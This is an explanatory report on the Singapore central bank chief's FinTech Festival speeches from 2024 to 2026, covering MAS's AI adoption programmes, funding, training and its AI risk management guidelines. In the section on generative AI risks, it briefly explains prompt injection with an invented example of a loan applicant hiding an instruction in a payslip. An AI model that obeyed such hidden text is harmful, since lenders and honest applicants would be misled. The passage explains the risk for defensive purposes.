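# Chia Der Jiun's Singapore FinTech Festival speeches on AI in finance, 2024 to 2026

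## The speaker, the regulator and the three festival appearances

Chia Der Jiun is the managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. He succeeded Ravi Menon in January 2024, according to Central Banking's page on *Chia Der Jiun*. Blockhead's *MAS MD Chia Der Jiun* (2024) also dates the handover to the start of the year. The managing director runs MAS. Its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, is also deputy prime minister.

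Chia has appeared at the Singapore FinTech Festival, a large conference and trade fair for financial technology, every November since taking office, and each time he has devoted more of his remarks to AI. The 2024 appearance was an on-stage interview, though some outlets reported it as a speech. He gave prepared keynotes in 2025 and 2026.

### One body with two jobs

Chia (2024), in *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2023/2024*, sorted the authority's work into "central banking, developmental and regulatory". As a regulator, MAS licenses and supervises banks, insurers, payment companies and other firms, which it calls financial institutions. Its developmental work, which is less usual for a central bank, is to make Singapore a bigger and more attractive financial centre. It therefore gives grants for trials of new technology and runs a "sandbox", which relaxes some rules while a firm tests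 a new product.

Finance is a large enough share of Singapore's economy to explain why the state promotes it. In a speech to the Institute of Banking and Finance, the minister Chee Hong Tat said financial and insurance services made up about 14% of GDP in 2024 and grew 6.8% that year.

AI concerns both the developmental and supervisory sides of MAS. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications may lend faster and more cheaply, which serves the developmental aim, but it may also turn down the wrong applicants or leak applicants' data, which concerns supervisors. Chia (2025), in *Creating the future of finance*, argued that the two aims support each other. He said that how quickly firms adopt AI and how much autonomy they give it depend heavily on how good their controls are, and that firms had told MAS they wanted more regulatory clarity. He compared this to the Mississippi, which carried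 farming and trade into the American interior but needed levees and floodwalls to do so safely.

The argument holds as long as firms want the rules. It is weaker where a control would protect customers but also drive business to another country, because a regulator with a stake in the industry's growth then has a reason to be lenient. Chia did not address this objection in the 2025 keynote. He came closest when he said that MAS had tried to introduce rules "in the right proportion, at the right time" and to aim them at the risks that called for them, but MAS itself decides what is right in each case.

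### The festival, and who announced what

MAS organises the festival with the Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN), in collaboration with the Association of Banks in Singapore. By Chia's figures, the first edition in 2016 drew 11,000 participants and 70 exhibitors, and the tenth in 2025 drew more than 65,000 participants and 600 exhibitors. MAS's *Singapore FinTech Festival 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports close to 70,000 participants from more than 150 countries and regions. The Singapore FinTech Festival website advertises 840 central banks, regulators and government organisations, so a policy announced there reaches many policymakers from elsewhere.

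MAS used the festival this way well before Chia. Euromoney's *MAS launches latest range of fintech initiatives* recommends that anyone who wants the practical news behind the buzzwords start with the address by Menon, then the managing director. In 2023, Menon set out plans to link Singapore's instant payments with those of other countries and to run a live pilot of digital central bank money, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Key Initiatives at FinTech Festival 2023*.

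Since then Menon, Gan and Chia have all spoken at the festival, and their announcements are easy to misattribute. Menon gave the 2024 plenary keynote on 6 November as chairman of GFTN (Menon, 2024, *SFF 2024 Plenary Keynote*). He announced the network's launch, as Chia said on stage the next day.

Gan spoke on 18 November 2026, the day before Chia's keynote. In *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, Gan (2026) announced three National AI Missions for financial services. One concerns safe transactions by AI agents, which was also Chia's subject the following morning, so readers could well confuse the two speeches. Gan also made AI announcements outside the festival that year. In June, Tan Nai Lun (2026), in *Singapore to upgrade PayNow, launch new finance institute to drive innovation*, reported the institute and a plan to train 100,000 professionals in AI.

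At the 2025 festival, Chia launched BuildFin.ai, a programme in which firms, technology providers and researchers work on shared AI problems, and opened a consultation on guidelines for managing AI risk. In 2026 he announced a sandbox for AI agents that move digital money and a "Know Your Agent" protocol, a common way for banks to find out whom an AI agent represents.

### Generative AI, agents and tokenised money

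In the 2024 interview Chia said the financial industry had ten years or more of experience with AI, mostly with machine-learning models that score or classify. One such model estimates how likely a card payment is to be fraudulent. Generative AI instead produces text, speech, images or code, so a bank can use it to summarise a long credit file or draft a reply to a customer. For a supervisor, the practical difference is that generated text is harder to check than a fraud score, which a bank can compare with what later turned out to be fraud. Chia therefore described the problem in 2024 as working out the "delta", meaning what generative AI adds to the risks firms already knew how to manage.

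An AI agent carries out steps or transactions itself. Chia's example in 2025 was a bank's agent that handles a credit application from underwriting through to approval, whereas ordinary generative AI would only produce a summary for the loan officer. A customer agent works for the customer, and might compare accounts or pay bills. Chia mentioned customer agents in one sentence in 2025 and made them a main subject in 2026.

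A normal bank deposit is an entry in the bank's books, and moving it means asking the bank to change the entry. A tokenised deposit, one form of tokenised money, is still a claim on the bank, but the bank records it as a digital token that software can transfer, if necessary only when certain conditions are met. Stablecoins, which do a similar job, are tokens whose issuer ties their value to something else, usually a currency. Central banks can issue tokens too, and those for use between financial institutions are called wholesale central bank digital currency.

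The same technique works for assets such as bonds and fund units, and this is what Chia usually means by tokenisation. The tokenised money and assets depend on each other. He explained in 2024 that two investors will not normally swap a bond token directly for a fund token. One pays the other, so they need sound money in token form.

MAS has tried this with its own debt. Chia said in November 2025 that it would sell tokenised MAS Bills to primary dealers, the banks that bid at its auctions, and settle the sale in central bank digital currency. It did so a year later. Goh (2026) reports in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* that MAS issued S$100 million of four-week bills on 6 November 2026, and that the five participating banks applied for more than double the amount on offer. MAS plans further live trials in 2027.

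One of the uses Chia described in 2026 combines AI agents with tokenised money to manage company treasuries. An agent monitors a company's cash and upcoming payments, decides when and where to move funds, and moves them as tokenised deposits. The company sets the agent's mandate, and the bank sets the terms on which it accepts each instruction.

### How much of each appearance was about AI

The shares below are estimates based on the length of the text for 2024 and 2025, and on MAS's description of the speech for 2026.

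| Date | Title | Form | Share on AI | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2024 | "MAS' Fintech Vision" | Interview with Manisha Tank | About an eighth | Sustainable finance, tokenisation, payments, the US election, quantum computing |
| 13 November 2025 | "Creating the future of finance: a journey of innovation and collaboration" | Keynote | About a third | Tokenisation and stablecoins (about half), ten years of the festival |
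| 19 November 2026 | "Advancing the Future of Finance: From Foundation to Scale" | Keynote | Perhaps half | Tokenised markets |

The broadcaster Manisha Tank interviewed Chia in 2024 and chose the order of topics. *MAS' Fintech Vision* (Mondo Visione, 2024) carries MAS's edited transcript of the session, which MAS calls a fireside chat and the organisers titled *In Conversation with Chia Der Jiun, Managing Director, Monetary Authority of Singapore* (GFTN). Tank began with Donald Trump's election victory, then asked about Chia's general vision, payments and tokenisation before asking what MAS expected of firms that use generative AI. Sustainable finance came next and got more time than AI did, and payments got slightly more.

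In a short answer on AI, Chia said that regulator and industry were "walking in step with each other" and that neither should get too far ahead. MAS had therefore started with Project MindForge, a consortium with the industry, rather than with rules. The consortium was set up to agree on the new risks, such as invented facts and leaked data, and MAS had begun work on guidance only afterwards.

By 2025 he was choosing the subjects himself, and he chose AI and tokenisation. AI came first, but tokenisation ran longer. He cut payments to a short account of what Singapore had already built and dropped sustainable finance. The AI part was broader than the year before, covering everything from transcription tools to agents, as well as staff training.

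The 2026 festival programme, *The Annual Global Gathering of Policy, Finance & Technology*, scheduled Chia for half an hour on the main stage. MAS's summary of Chia (2026), in *Advancing the Future of Finance*, lists two themes, scaling up tokenised markets and then safe AI agents. The estimate that "perhaps half" of the speech concerned AI is based on this summary. It is the least certain of the three figures because the planned sandbox for agents and digital money belongs to both themes. AI's share had grown since the earlier speeches, while the subject had narrowed to agents.

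### How the press covered the 2024 interview

Press coverage of the 2024 interview focused mostly on digital assets. Blockhead, which covers crypto and finance, took its headline from Chia's remark that the "potential is there" for asset tokenisation, and mentioned generative AI in only part of one sentence. In The Business Times, Chakraborty's (2024) *MAS to focus on collaboration in regulating digital assets and GenAI* opens with stablecoins and reaches AI about halfway down, but then covers it properly, including the plan for guidelines on model risk.

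Other outlets built their reports around three words Chia gave when Tank asked for his overall vision: community, collaboration and capabilities. Vulcan Post's *MAS’ new MD makes 1st appearance at SFF, shares overall vision* (2024) opens with them and covers generative AI after payments and tokenisation. It also calls Menon the chairman of MAS, but he was the chairman of GFTN. Fintech News Singapore's report opens the same way and gives AI two sentences towards the end. Its separate festival round-up describes the interview as Chia's first festival "speech" and highlights payments. Banking Frontiers' *MAS* (2024), a December magazine piece, also opens with the three words but gives generative AI its own heading.

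DigiconAsia ranks AI fourth among five themes. It is a poor source for Chia's wording because the sentences it quotes from him on payments and tokenisation do not appear in MAS's transcript.

Blockhead's coverage was fair to the interview. AI took up about an eighth of it, and Chia said that digital assets were "currently where we are focusing a lot of our time". But Blockhead did not mention the guidance on model risk, which Chia covered in a few lines near the end of his AI answer. That guidance was the forerunner of the guidelines that MAS put out for consultation a year later.

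In 2026, by contrast, the press put AI agents ahead of tokenised markets. MAS listed tokenised markets first in its summary of the keynote, but Goh led with Chia's advice against giving AI agents your login details and left the tokenised bills to the end. Benicia Tan's *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (2026) also opened with agents.

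## How MAS helps firms adopt AI

Most of the AI that Chia described in his 2025 keynote did ordinary office work. He said staff at financial institutions used it to look things up, summarise documents, write first drafts, transcribe speech and translate. Firms were also piloting or using AI assistants in more specialised jobs, such as programming, marketing, customer service, investment advice, credit underwriting and fraud detection. Agents, which made headlines in 2026, were only "emerging" at the time. Besides the agent for credit applications, he mentioned one that handles a standard insurance claim from start to finish.

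Chia did not say how many firms had reached each stage, but the list suggests that AI had moved closer to customers since July 2024. He said then that firms around the world were cautiously piloting generative AI in middle-office and back-office work, and that firms in Singapore varied widely in how ready they were.

Because firms differ in how far they have adopted AI, MAS runs separate programmes for those that are ahead and those that are behind. It also pays for training and has written AI Risk Management Guidelines for the whole sector.

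### Competency centres and BuildFin.ai

An AI competency centre is a team inside a bank or insurer that builds AI tools, often for the firm's operations in other countries as well. The firm supplies the staff and the projects, and MAS offers grants towards the cost. Singapore gets the skilled jobs, and some firms try a tool there before using it elsewhere.

Chia said in the 2025 keynote that more than 30 financial institutions had set up such centres, but he seems to have used the term loosely. Four months earlier, in *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2024/2025*, Chia (2025) said that more than 30 firms had "AI functions" in Singapore and that "several" of these served as global competency centres. So the keynote figure probably counts firms with some kind of AI team in the country, and fewer of those teams work for their whole group. Chia gave no newer count when he discussed innovation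 in July 2026.

BuildFin.ai, the programme for shared AI problems, is also for firms that are already good at AI, but MAS wants the results to benefit the rest of the sector.

The first problem is Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Its speakers switch between languages and dialects within a conversation, and existing transcription tools struggle with this, as Fintech News Singapore reported. The financial institutions are to pool their data, and the state research agency A*STAR is to develop a speech-to-text model with them. A bank that wants AI to summarise its customer calls needs good transcripts first, and a small bank has few calls to train a model on.

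Singlish also appealed to headline writers, as in finews.asia's *MAS Launches AI Initiative to Tackle Complexity of Singlish*. But neither MAS nor A*STAR appears to have announced a finished model by early December 2026.

An earlier project suggests that this kind of work can be slow. In July 2024 Chia announced AI Collider, a programme in which firms would contribute data and AI models to a shared platform with privacy protections. Its first pilot would look for scams by following suspicious money across several banks. He promised more details "in due course", but did not mention the programme in the 2025 keynote.

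In July 2026, two years after the first announcement, cross-bank scam detection was still a trial. Chia (2026) said in *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026* that MAS, the police, the government technology agency GovTech and five banks were testing whether AI detects more scams when it learns from data that banks and public agencies pool. He expected findings in 2027, which would help MAS decide whether the industry needs a permanent system.

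### PathFin.ai

PathFin.ai is mainly for firms that started adopting AI later. Financial institutions and technology companies tell other members how they got a particular use of AI to work. In return, members can search a library of tools and good practice that others in the industry have tried. Training providers offer courses to match the tool a firm picks. One tool in the library manages a company's cash in several currencies, and another is an agent that processes insurance claims.

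The programme helps firms mainly by saving them effort. Without it, a small insurer that wants to automate claims would have to find suppliers, compare them and discover the pitfalls itself.

Membership has grown quickly. In July 2025 Chia counted 20 financial institutions, from banking, insurance, capital markets and payments. The minister Chee Hong Tat put the number at over 80 in October, and Chia said it was over 100 in November. By June 2026 there were more than 200, according to a Straits Times article that Singapore Law Watch carries. Chee also opened the library, which MAS calls a knowledge hub, in October 2025. It started with examples from sales and marketing, customer operations, risk management, and engineering.

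These figures count members, and a firm can join without installing anything from the library. The quality of the library is hard to judge from outside. FNArena's *Finnate Listed on PathFin.ai Knowledge Hub under the MAS Pathfinder Programme* (2026) mentions an independent review and verification before the listing, so there is some check on suppliers. But this is a press release from Finnate, the supplier, which has an interest in making the check sound demanding.

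### Training the workforce

In July 2024 Chia said that MAS and the Institute of Banking and Finance (IBF), which accredits training for the sector, had commissioned a study of how generative AI would change jobs in finance. He expected people to spend less time collecting information and more time analysing what AI produced. He also expected new jobs in areas such as data management and AI governance.

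The Generative AI Jobs Transformation Map followed. It sets out how generative AI affects each of the main roles in the sector and what people in those roles need to learn. An updated version dates from October 2025, according to Ang and Samynathan (2026) in *Fintech 2026*. IBF was also working with nine firms on a pilot to see how AI could change eight existing roles.

The training became much larger in 2026. The plan to train up to 100,000 finance professionals runs for three years, with courses by NTUC LearningHub, the training arm of Singapore's trade union federation (IBF, 2026). Gan (2026), in *Singapore as a Trusted Connector in a Changing World*, put employment in the sector at around 200,000, so the target is about half the workforce. Eligible staff can get funding for up to 70% of the cost of one course, AI Foundation for Finance Professionals (NTUC, 2026).

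MAS's target of "up to 100,000" is a maximum. The foundation course teaches the basics, so MAS could reach the target without learning how many people can build a model or notice when one goes wrong. NUS-AIDF's *NUS- AIDF and IBF launch new courses on responsible use of AI* (2026) describes more specialised university training for finance staff who deploy and govern AI.

A separate scheme for students, the Young Talent Programme for AI in Finance, is meant to offer more than 1,000 internships and traineeships in the year from August 2026, TechNode Global (2026) reported. Students can apply from their second year at any of Singapore's autonomous universities, whatever their degree, according to SMU (2026). They attend an AI bootcamp and masterclasses and work on projects before a placement at a financial institution. The first students can only have started recently, so it is too early to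 know how many will get jobs.

### The Future of Finance Institute and the National AI Missions

By mid-2026 MAS had a good many programmes with similar names and overlapping aims. On 25 June, Gan announced a body to coordinate them, the Future of Finance Institute. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation* (2026) lists what it will offer:

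- a knowledge hub with tested uses of AI, guides and a list of suppliers
- an "innovation garage", where financial institutions, fintech firms and researchers develop tools together
- sandboxes for trying out new technology before release
- toolkits for putting it into use, including guides for AI agents

The knowledge hub builds on PathFin.ai, which the institute is taking over and plans to expand. The garage sounds very similar to BuildFin.ai, but Rahmat Lim & Partners do not mention BuildFin.ai among the projects the institute builds on, and it is unclear whether the two will merge.

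Chia said in July that the institute would open within a few months, and it opened on 3 November, starting with AI. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* that its interim chief executive, Alan Lim, also remains head of the financial infrastructure and AI office at MAS. Formally, MAS sets policy and the institute works with industry, but because Lim has a senior role in both, the institute is not yet very separate from the regulator. Its planned board would have members from MAS, large financial institutions, technology firms and universities.

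Gan announced the National AI Missions two weeks later. Besides the mission on AI agents, they include one on financial crime and one on lending. MAS (2026) and the institute published supporting initiatives the same day. *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (Chiang, 2026) gives the details.

The mission on financial crime builds on the scam trial with five banks. Gan argued that stolen money can pass through several institutions within minutes, while each bank sees only its own part of the chain of transfers. In early 2027 MAS will begin studying how to design a shared system and who would govern and run it. The trial's findings are also due in 2027, so MAS may be designing the system before it knows how well the method works.

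The lending mission is meant to help small and medium-sized companies. Lenders using traditional methods may miss signs that a small company is creditworthy, and Gan hopes AI with access to more data will detect them. MAS will invite technology companies to build and test tools on synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble real ones. This protects borrowers' privacy, but a tool that does well on synthetic records may do worse on real companies. Singapore will decide what permanent data systems it needs only after these trials.

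### Where the money comes from

MAS's announced AI funding comes through its Financial Sector Technology and Innovation Scheme (FSTI), a grant programme that started in 2015 and also funds much besides AI. Chia gave no figure for AI funding in his 2025 keynote.

| Announced | By | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | MAS | Up to S$150 million over three years | Third phase of the scheme, for technology and innovation generally |
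| 18 July 2024 | Chia and MAS | Up to S$100 million | AI and quantum computing together |
| August 2026 (press report) | MAS | S$220 million over three years | Fourth phase, for technology adoption, digital skills and fintech firms |

FF News' *MAS Commits Up To S$150 million for Technology and Innovation* reports the initial commitment of up to S$150 million. Central Banking's *MAS steps up support for AI and quantum computing capabilities* reports that the S$100 million was additional. Chia did not divide the S$100 million between AI and quantum computing. The government's Economic Development Board (EDB) lists co-funding rates of up to 50% and 30% for some of the grants, but those are for quantum projects. For AI, it mentions a larger version of an existing grant, which helps firms set up AI innovation centres in Singapore. This is the clearest link between a grant and the competency centres.

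In July 2025 Chia described the AI programmes but gave no new funding figure. MAS's annual report that year promised to support AI through the Financial Sector Technology and Innovation Scheme, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Central Bank Pledges Vigilance on Inflation, Scams and Climate Finance*. MAS later moved the scheme's end date from March to 16 July 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS extends Financial Sector Technology and Innovation Scheme until 16 July 2026*. One part of the scheme pays for industry-wide infrastructure and might suit BuildFin.ai, but Chia did not say who was paying for the Singlish model.

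The S$220 million is more than the S$150 million of 2023, but it is arguably a small cut from the third phase's ceiling of S$250 million, which included an extra S$100 million. Sharma (2026), in *Singapore raises FinTech backing to $173m as AI adoption gathers pace*, presents it as an increase. The money also has to cover other things, including stipends for at least 1,000 fintech internships (HCAMag, *Singapore commits S$220 million to boost FinTech's talent pipeline*).

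In July 2026, Chia promised "significant investments" through the Future of Finance Institute but again gave no figure. The tokenised MAS Bills sold that November were borrowing, not AI funding, though their value happened to match the 2024 sum.

### Can shared tools stop the winner taking all?

Shortly before the 2026 festival, Chia gave his clearest reason for helping firms that are behind in adopting AI. "We don't want AI to be unlevelling competition too much," he told The Business Times (Tan, 2026, *AI should not lead to a winner-takes-all scenario*). He argued that regulators should make sure smaller institutions can adopt AI too, so that the technology does not entrench the large ones.

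It is reasonable to worry that small firms will fall behind on AI. Much of the cost is the same whatever a firm's size, because every firm has to find a tool, test it and write rules for its use. A large bank can spread that cost over millions of customers. If PathFin.ai lets a small firm skip some of this work, the small firm gains more relative to its size than a large bank does. Pooled data should help even more, because a small firm cannot buy as much data as a large bank collects in the normal course of business.

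However, large firms can also use the shared tools, and they have more engineers to fit them into existing systems. The tools may therefore help all firms without narrowing the gap between large and small ones.

PathFin.ai also depends on firms sharing what they have learned. Chia said in July 2025 that AI would increasingly be a "competitive differentiator" between financial institutions. If he is right, a bank has good reason to share its meeting summariser but keep its best credit model to itself. Sharing is easier to justify for scam detection, because banks benefit when other banks stop transfers of stolen money.

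The third problem is that MAS also helps firms that already lead in AI. Grants for AI centres go to firms that can staff one, and BuildFin.ai starts with firms that have "leading AI capabilities". This makes sense if the aim is to attract global banks to Singapore, but it conflicts with the aim of a level playing field. The mission on small-business lending does not resolve this conflict, because it helps small borrowers, and the lender that benefits most could be a large bank.

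The available data don't show how much PathFin.ai helps small firms. The programme has grown from 20 to more than 200 members, so it probably now reaches well beyond the biggest banks, but the published totals are not broken down by size. MAS also doesn't seem to have published how many small members have used a tool from the library, or what they gained from it. My guess is that sharing helps small firms catch up on routine work such as document summaries and standard claims, and helps much less where a firm's own data and engineers give it an advantage.

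## Risks of AI and the guidelines for financial firms

If PathFin.ai and the other programmes work as intended, many firms with little experience of checking AI will soon depend on it. MAS supervises their use of AI mainly through the AI Risk Management Guidelines, which it issued in final form on 7 October 2026. Work on the guidelines started with a list of risks, and Chia briefly described the main ones in his 2024 speech.

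### What generative AI adds

Chia named five problems: weak explainability, difficult verification, hallucination, prompt injection and data leakage. He assumed a fintech audience knew them, so he gave no examples. The banking examples here are therefore only illustrations.

Explainability means being able to say why a model produced a particular result. When an older credit model gives someone a low score, the bank can usually work out which inputs lowered it, such as missed payments. A language model that reads the whole application and recommends refusal can also generate a well-written reason. But that reason may have little to do with how the model reached its recommendation, and a bank that passes it on could be misleading the customer without knowing it.

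Checking a model's output is hard mostly because of the work involved. Suppose a model condenses a company's 80-page credit file into one page. To be sure that the summary omits no debt, a loan officer has to read the whole file, which is the work the bank bought the tool to avoid. The officer will probably check some summaries and trust the rest.

Hallucinations are false statements that a model produces as fluently as true ones. For example, a bank's chatbot might tell a customer that they can repay their mortgage early without a fee when the contract sets one.

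Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider hides an instruction in the material a language model is given to work on. It can succeed because the model receives both its instructions and the material as text and does not reliably distinguish between them. For example, a loan applicant might hide a line in an uploaded payslip telling the model to treat the income as confirmed.

Data often leaks through carelessness. An employee might paste a client's accounts into an outside chatbot, or an internal assistant with access to too many files might include one client's details in an answer to another.

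Some of these risks predate generative AI. Banks already had trouble explaining their more complex fraud models, and staff could already leak data by emailing a file to the wrong person. Chia spoke of "greater difficulty" with explainability and verification, which is a difference in degree. Hallucination and prompt injection are the two risks with no close counterpart in a model that takes in numbers and returns a score.

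### Consumer harm, financial stability and the flood comparison

In the 2025 keynote, Chia said that uncontrolled use of AI could harm consumers and put financial stability at risk, comparing it to a river flooding. The wrong answer about the mortgage fee is an example of harm to consumers. Chia did not explain how AI might threaten stability, but this could plausibly happen if many banks relied on the same model or supplier. They could then all underestimate the same kind of loan risk or lose a service on the same day.

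The comparison with the Mississippi's levees doesn't fit the history very well, because a levee has to be built before a flood, and firms had been using AI for years before MAS proposed these guidelines.

MAS's guidelines apply to each firm separately, so a bank could follow all of them and still depend on the same supplier as its rivals. The bank couldn't see this shared dependence in its own records, but MAS could find it by comparing records across firms.

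In July 2026, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed a taskforce to strengthen the sector's joint defences against cyber and technology risks from the most advanced AI models (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

### Why the consortium came before the rules

Chia argued for waiting before setting rules. In 2024 he said that a regulator that acts too early may bring in something "not quite mature and not quite fully considered". Firms then spend money complying with it while the technology changes. Detailed rules written in 2021 for scoring models would probably have missed prompt injection. But a regulator that acts too late leaves customers exposed, and firms may have to rebuild systems they have paid for.

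Chia took a middle course with Project MindForge, whose members examined what could go wrong at each stage of an AI system's life, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. In Mondo Visione's transcript, Chia says they worked this way because a bank and its supervisor need a "common language" for the risks, and because both had to build up their capabilities.

The firms that would have to follow the rules helped define the risks. They know their systems best, but they also have an incentive to favour a list of risks that their existing controls already cover.

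The other difficulty is that firms wanted clarity, as Chia reported in 2025. A bank that doesn't know what its supervisor will expect may hold back a useful tool, or release it with controls that later prove too weak. Chia said MAS "did not run ahead of innovation with prescriptive regulation" and had used the time to reach a shared understanding of the risks. That explains why the guidelines came after that work, but it doesn't show that they had to take so long. MindForge began in 2023, and the last of the guidelines take effect in October 2028.

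The delay is easier to defend because banks were already subject to MAS requirements on technology risk and outsourcing. MAS had also issued 14 principles in 2018 on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI, according to Linklaters' *MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*.

### From a list of risks to final guidelines

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | MindForge publishes its framework of AI risks |
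| 7 November 2024 | Chia promises good practices on governance and guidance on model risk |
| 13 November 2025 | MAS opens a consultation on draft guidelines; MindForge publishes its Executive Handbook |
| 31 January 2026 | The consultation closes |
| 20 March 2026 | The detailed companion, the Operationalisation Handbook, appears |
| 7 October 2026 | MAS issues the final guidelines |
| 7 October 2027 | Expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect |
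| 7 October 2028 | Expectations on life cycle controls and capabilities take effect |

In 2024 Chia described the guidance as covering a model's data, development, deployment and monitoring. The 2025 draft added duties for boards and a register of everything a firm uses AI for.

Chia explained in the keynote that the MindForge handbooks were meant to show firms how to apply the guidelines. For instance, the guidelines require a firm to assess how much each use of AI matters, and the handbook gives examples of how to do it. MAS can then leave the guidelines fairly general, while the consortium updates the handbook as the technology changes.

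The Executive Handbook covers only the main components of good practice, and Chia promised a more detailed document for 2026. That document came out in March 2026 as part of a toolkit covering traditional AI, generative AI and agents, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026) reports 24 industry partners and says the handbook comes with case studies.

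MAS kept the promise, but it was still reviewing comments on its draft guidelines when the toolkit appeared, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* points out. The consortium had therefore written a companion to guidelines that could still change. Four days after the toolkit appeared, the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on guardrails for generative AI, which gave banks another document to reconcile with the others.

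### How the press covered the 2025 keynote

News coverage in 2025 focused on the AI guidelines, although Chia spent longer on tokenisation. Siew (2025), in *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector*, led with the guidelines on the day. finews.asia's *MAS Releases Proposed Guidelines on AI Risk Management* also led with them, opening with the regulatory clarity firms had been asking for. Neither headline mentions Chia, tokenisation or the help for firms that are behind on AI.

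One reason may be that journalists didn't need the speech. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) published a separate statement on the consultation that day, and finews.asia cites a statement as its source. Law firms then wrote to their clients about the draft itself. Anyone who read only this coverage would have learned what MAS proposed, but probably not why it had waited, since Chia made that argument in the speech.

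### What a firm has to do

MAS guidelines are not law, and a firm that departs from them doesn't commit an offence. But MAS can take the departure into account when judging how risky the firm is, so banks usually take the guidelines seriously. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters described the draft as generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but still expected firms to need major compliance work.

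The draft guidelines apply to every financial institution, with more requirements for those that use AI more. All need at least a basic AI policy. Those that have built AI into their business processes also need a framework for overseeing it, an inventory of where they use it, and a method for assessing how much each use matters. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* sets out the details.

A model that approves personal loans of up to S$5,000 without a loan officer counts as AI under the draft guidelines if it learned from the lender's past loans. A fixed rule that rejects everyone below a certain income would not, because the draft excludes tools that only follow pre-set logic.

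The first step is oversight, in which the board decides how much risk it will accept from automated lending and senior managers decide who is responsible for the model. The draft also proposes that the lender set up a dedicated committee, with members from different parts of the firm, if its overall use of AI poses a material risk.

The lender then enters the model in its inventory. The draft distinguishes the model, which turns an applicant's data into a score, from the system around it and from the use case, which here is approving small loans. The distinction matters because the lender might use the same score to decide who gets a leaflet about credit cards, where a mistake would do much less damage.

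The lender then assesses the model, covering at least impact, complexity and reliance. Each loan is small, but the impact is considerable because the model may decide thousands of them and a wrong refusal could send someone to a more expensive lender. The complexity is modest for a scoring model. Reliance is high because nobody checks the decision. The lender makes the assessment twice, once as if it had no controls and once with them. If a loan officer reviews every refusal close to the cut-off, the second rating should be lower.

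The rating determines how strict the life cycle controls need to be. The draft lists 12 areas for these controls, and data is likely to cause problems first. The lender knows how its past borrowers repaid, but not how the people it turned away would have repaid, so its records may not represent the applicants the model will assess. The lender also has to define what a fair outcome is and test for bias. Leaving race out of the data isn't enough to prevent bias if an applicant's address or employer provides much the same information.

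Someone independent reviews the model before launch. Afterwards, the lender monitors whether more borrowers default than the model predicted, and controls any changes to the model, including retraining. A high-risk use also needs a contingency plan, which might be to go back to using loan officers. The lender needs competent staff and suitable computer systems for this work.

The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. In Singapore, the lender assesses how risky its AI is, and MAS can challenge that assessment. This spares firms a good deal of work on harmless tools, but a firm can also rate its own model's risk too low until a supervisor reviews it.

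### What the industry criticised

The most detailed response available came from the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body with about 150 members, including banks and asset managers. In its letter of 30 January 2026, ASIFMA (2026) supported the aim and general approach but objected to many of the details.

ASIFMA's most persuasive objection is to using complexity as a main measure of risk. Most of its members opposed this because a simple model can seriously harm customers, while a complex internal tool may not harm them at all. The loan model, for example, gets a lower risk rating because it is simple, but its simplicity doesn't reduce the harm to an applicant who is refused. The draft also treated all AI agents as complex, which ASIFMA thought made the measure less useful. There is a case for keeping complexity as a secondary factor, which ASIFMA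 accepted, because complex models are harder to test.

ASIFMA warned that a full inventory entry for every use of AI would be an "immense operational burden" and could discourage firms from adopting new tools. It wanted full entries only for higher-risk uses, and asked whether several agents running on one system each need an entry. But a firm can't know which uses are low-risk until it has found them, so even ASIFMA's version needs some kind of complete list.

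It argued that firms do not need a new committee if their existing risk committees can do the job. It also argued that international banks should be able to rely on global or regional committees, and that the senior officer responsible need not be based in Singapore. This would avoid duplication, though MAS might find it harder to get answers from someone in London about a loan model in Singapore.

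Another worry was how the draft treated suppliers. A bank can ask questions about an AI tool it buys and test it, but the draft also seemed to cover suppliers that use AI somewhere in their own work, which will soon be most of them. ASIFMA wrote that most financial institutions wanted to limit the scope to AI they buy directly.

ASIFMA also doubted that every system could have a "kill switch" and suggested alternatives such as limiting how fast a system may act. It considered it unrealistic to reproduce a model's results exactly. It asked MAS to define "protected attributes" for Singapore, a definition the lender in the example would need before it could test for bias.

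ASIFMA represents firms that would have to pay for compliance, so it understandably prefers lighter duties. A borrower refused a loan because of a faulty model might well want a longer inventory and a stricter review.

### The final guidelines

When the final guidelines came out, Tan reported that MAS said respondents had expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach in proportion to risk. ASIFMA's letter is consistent with that, so respondents could strongly support the approach and still disagree about many of the details.

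The clearest change from the draft is the timing. The draft proposed a 12-month transition, which ASIFMA would accept if MAS supplied checklists and templates, though it suggested phasing in the harder parts. The final version gives firms until October 2027 for oversight and risk management systems and until October 2028 for life cycle controls and capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. ASIFMA had also wanted more time for the inventory, which is due by October 2027 if MAS kept the draft's grouping.

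The small-loan lender could therefore rate its model as high-risk in October 2027 and have another year to bring the controls up to standard. MAS's older rules would still apply during that year.

MAS seems to have conceded less on suppliers. Firms are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A lender that rents its loan model therefore can't pass responsibility to the vendor. That is fair to the borrower, who didn't choose the vendor, but it will be hard on small lenders with little power to make a large technology company let them inspect its model. ASIFMA's suggestion that suppliers provide certificates might help them.

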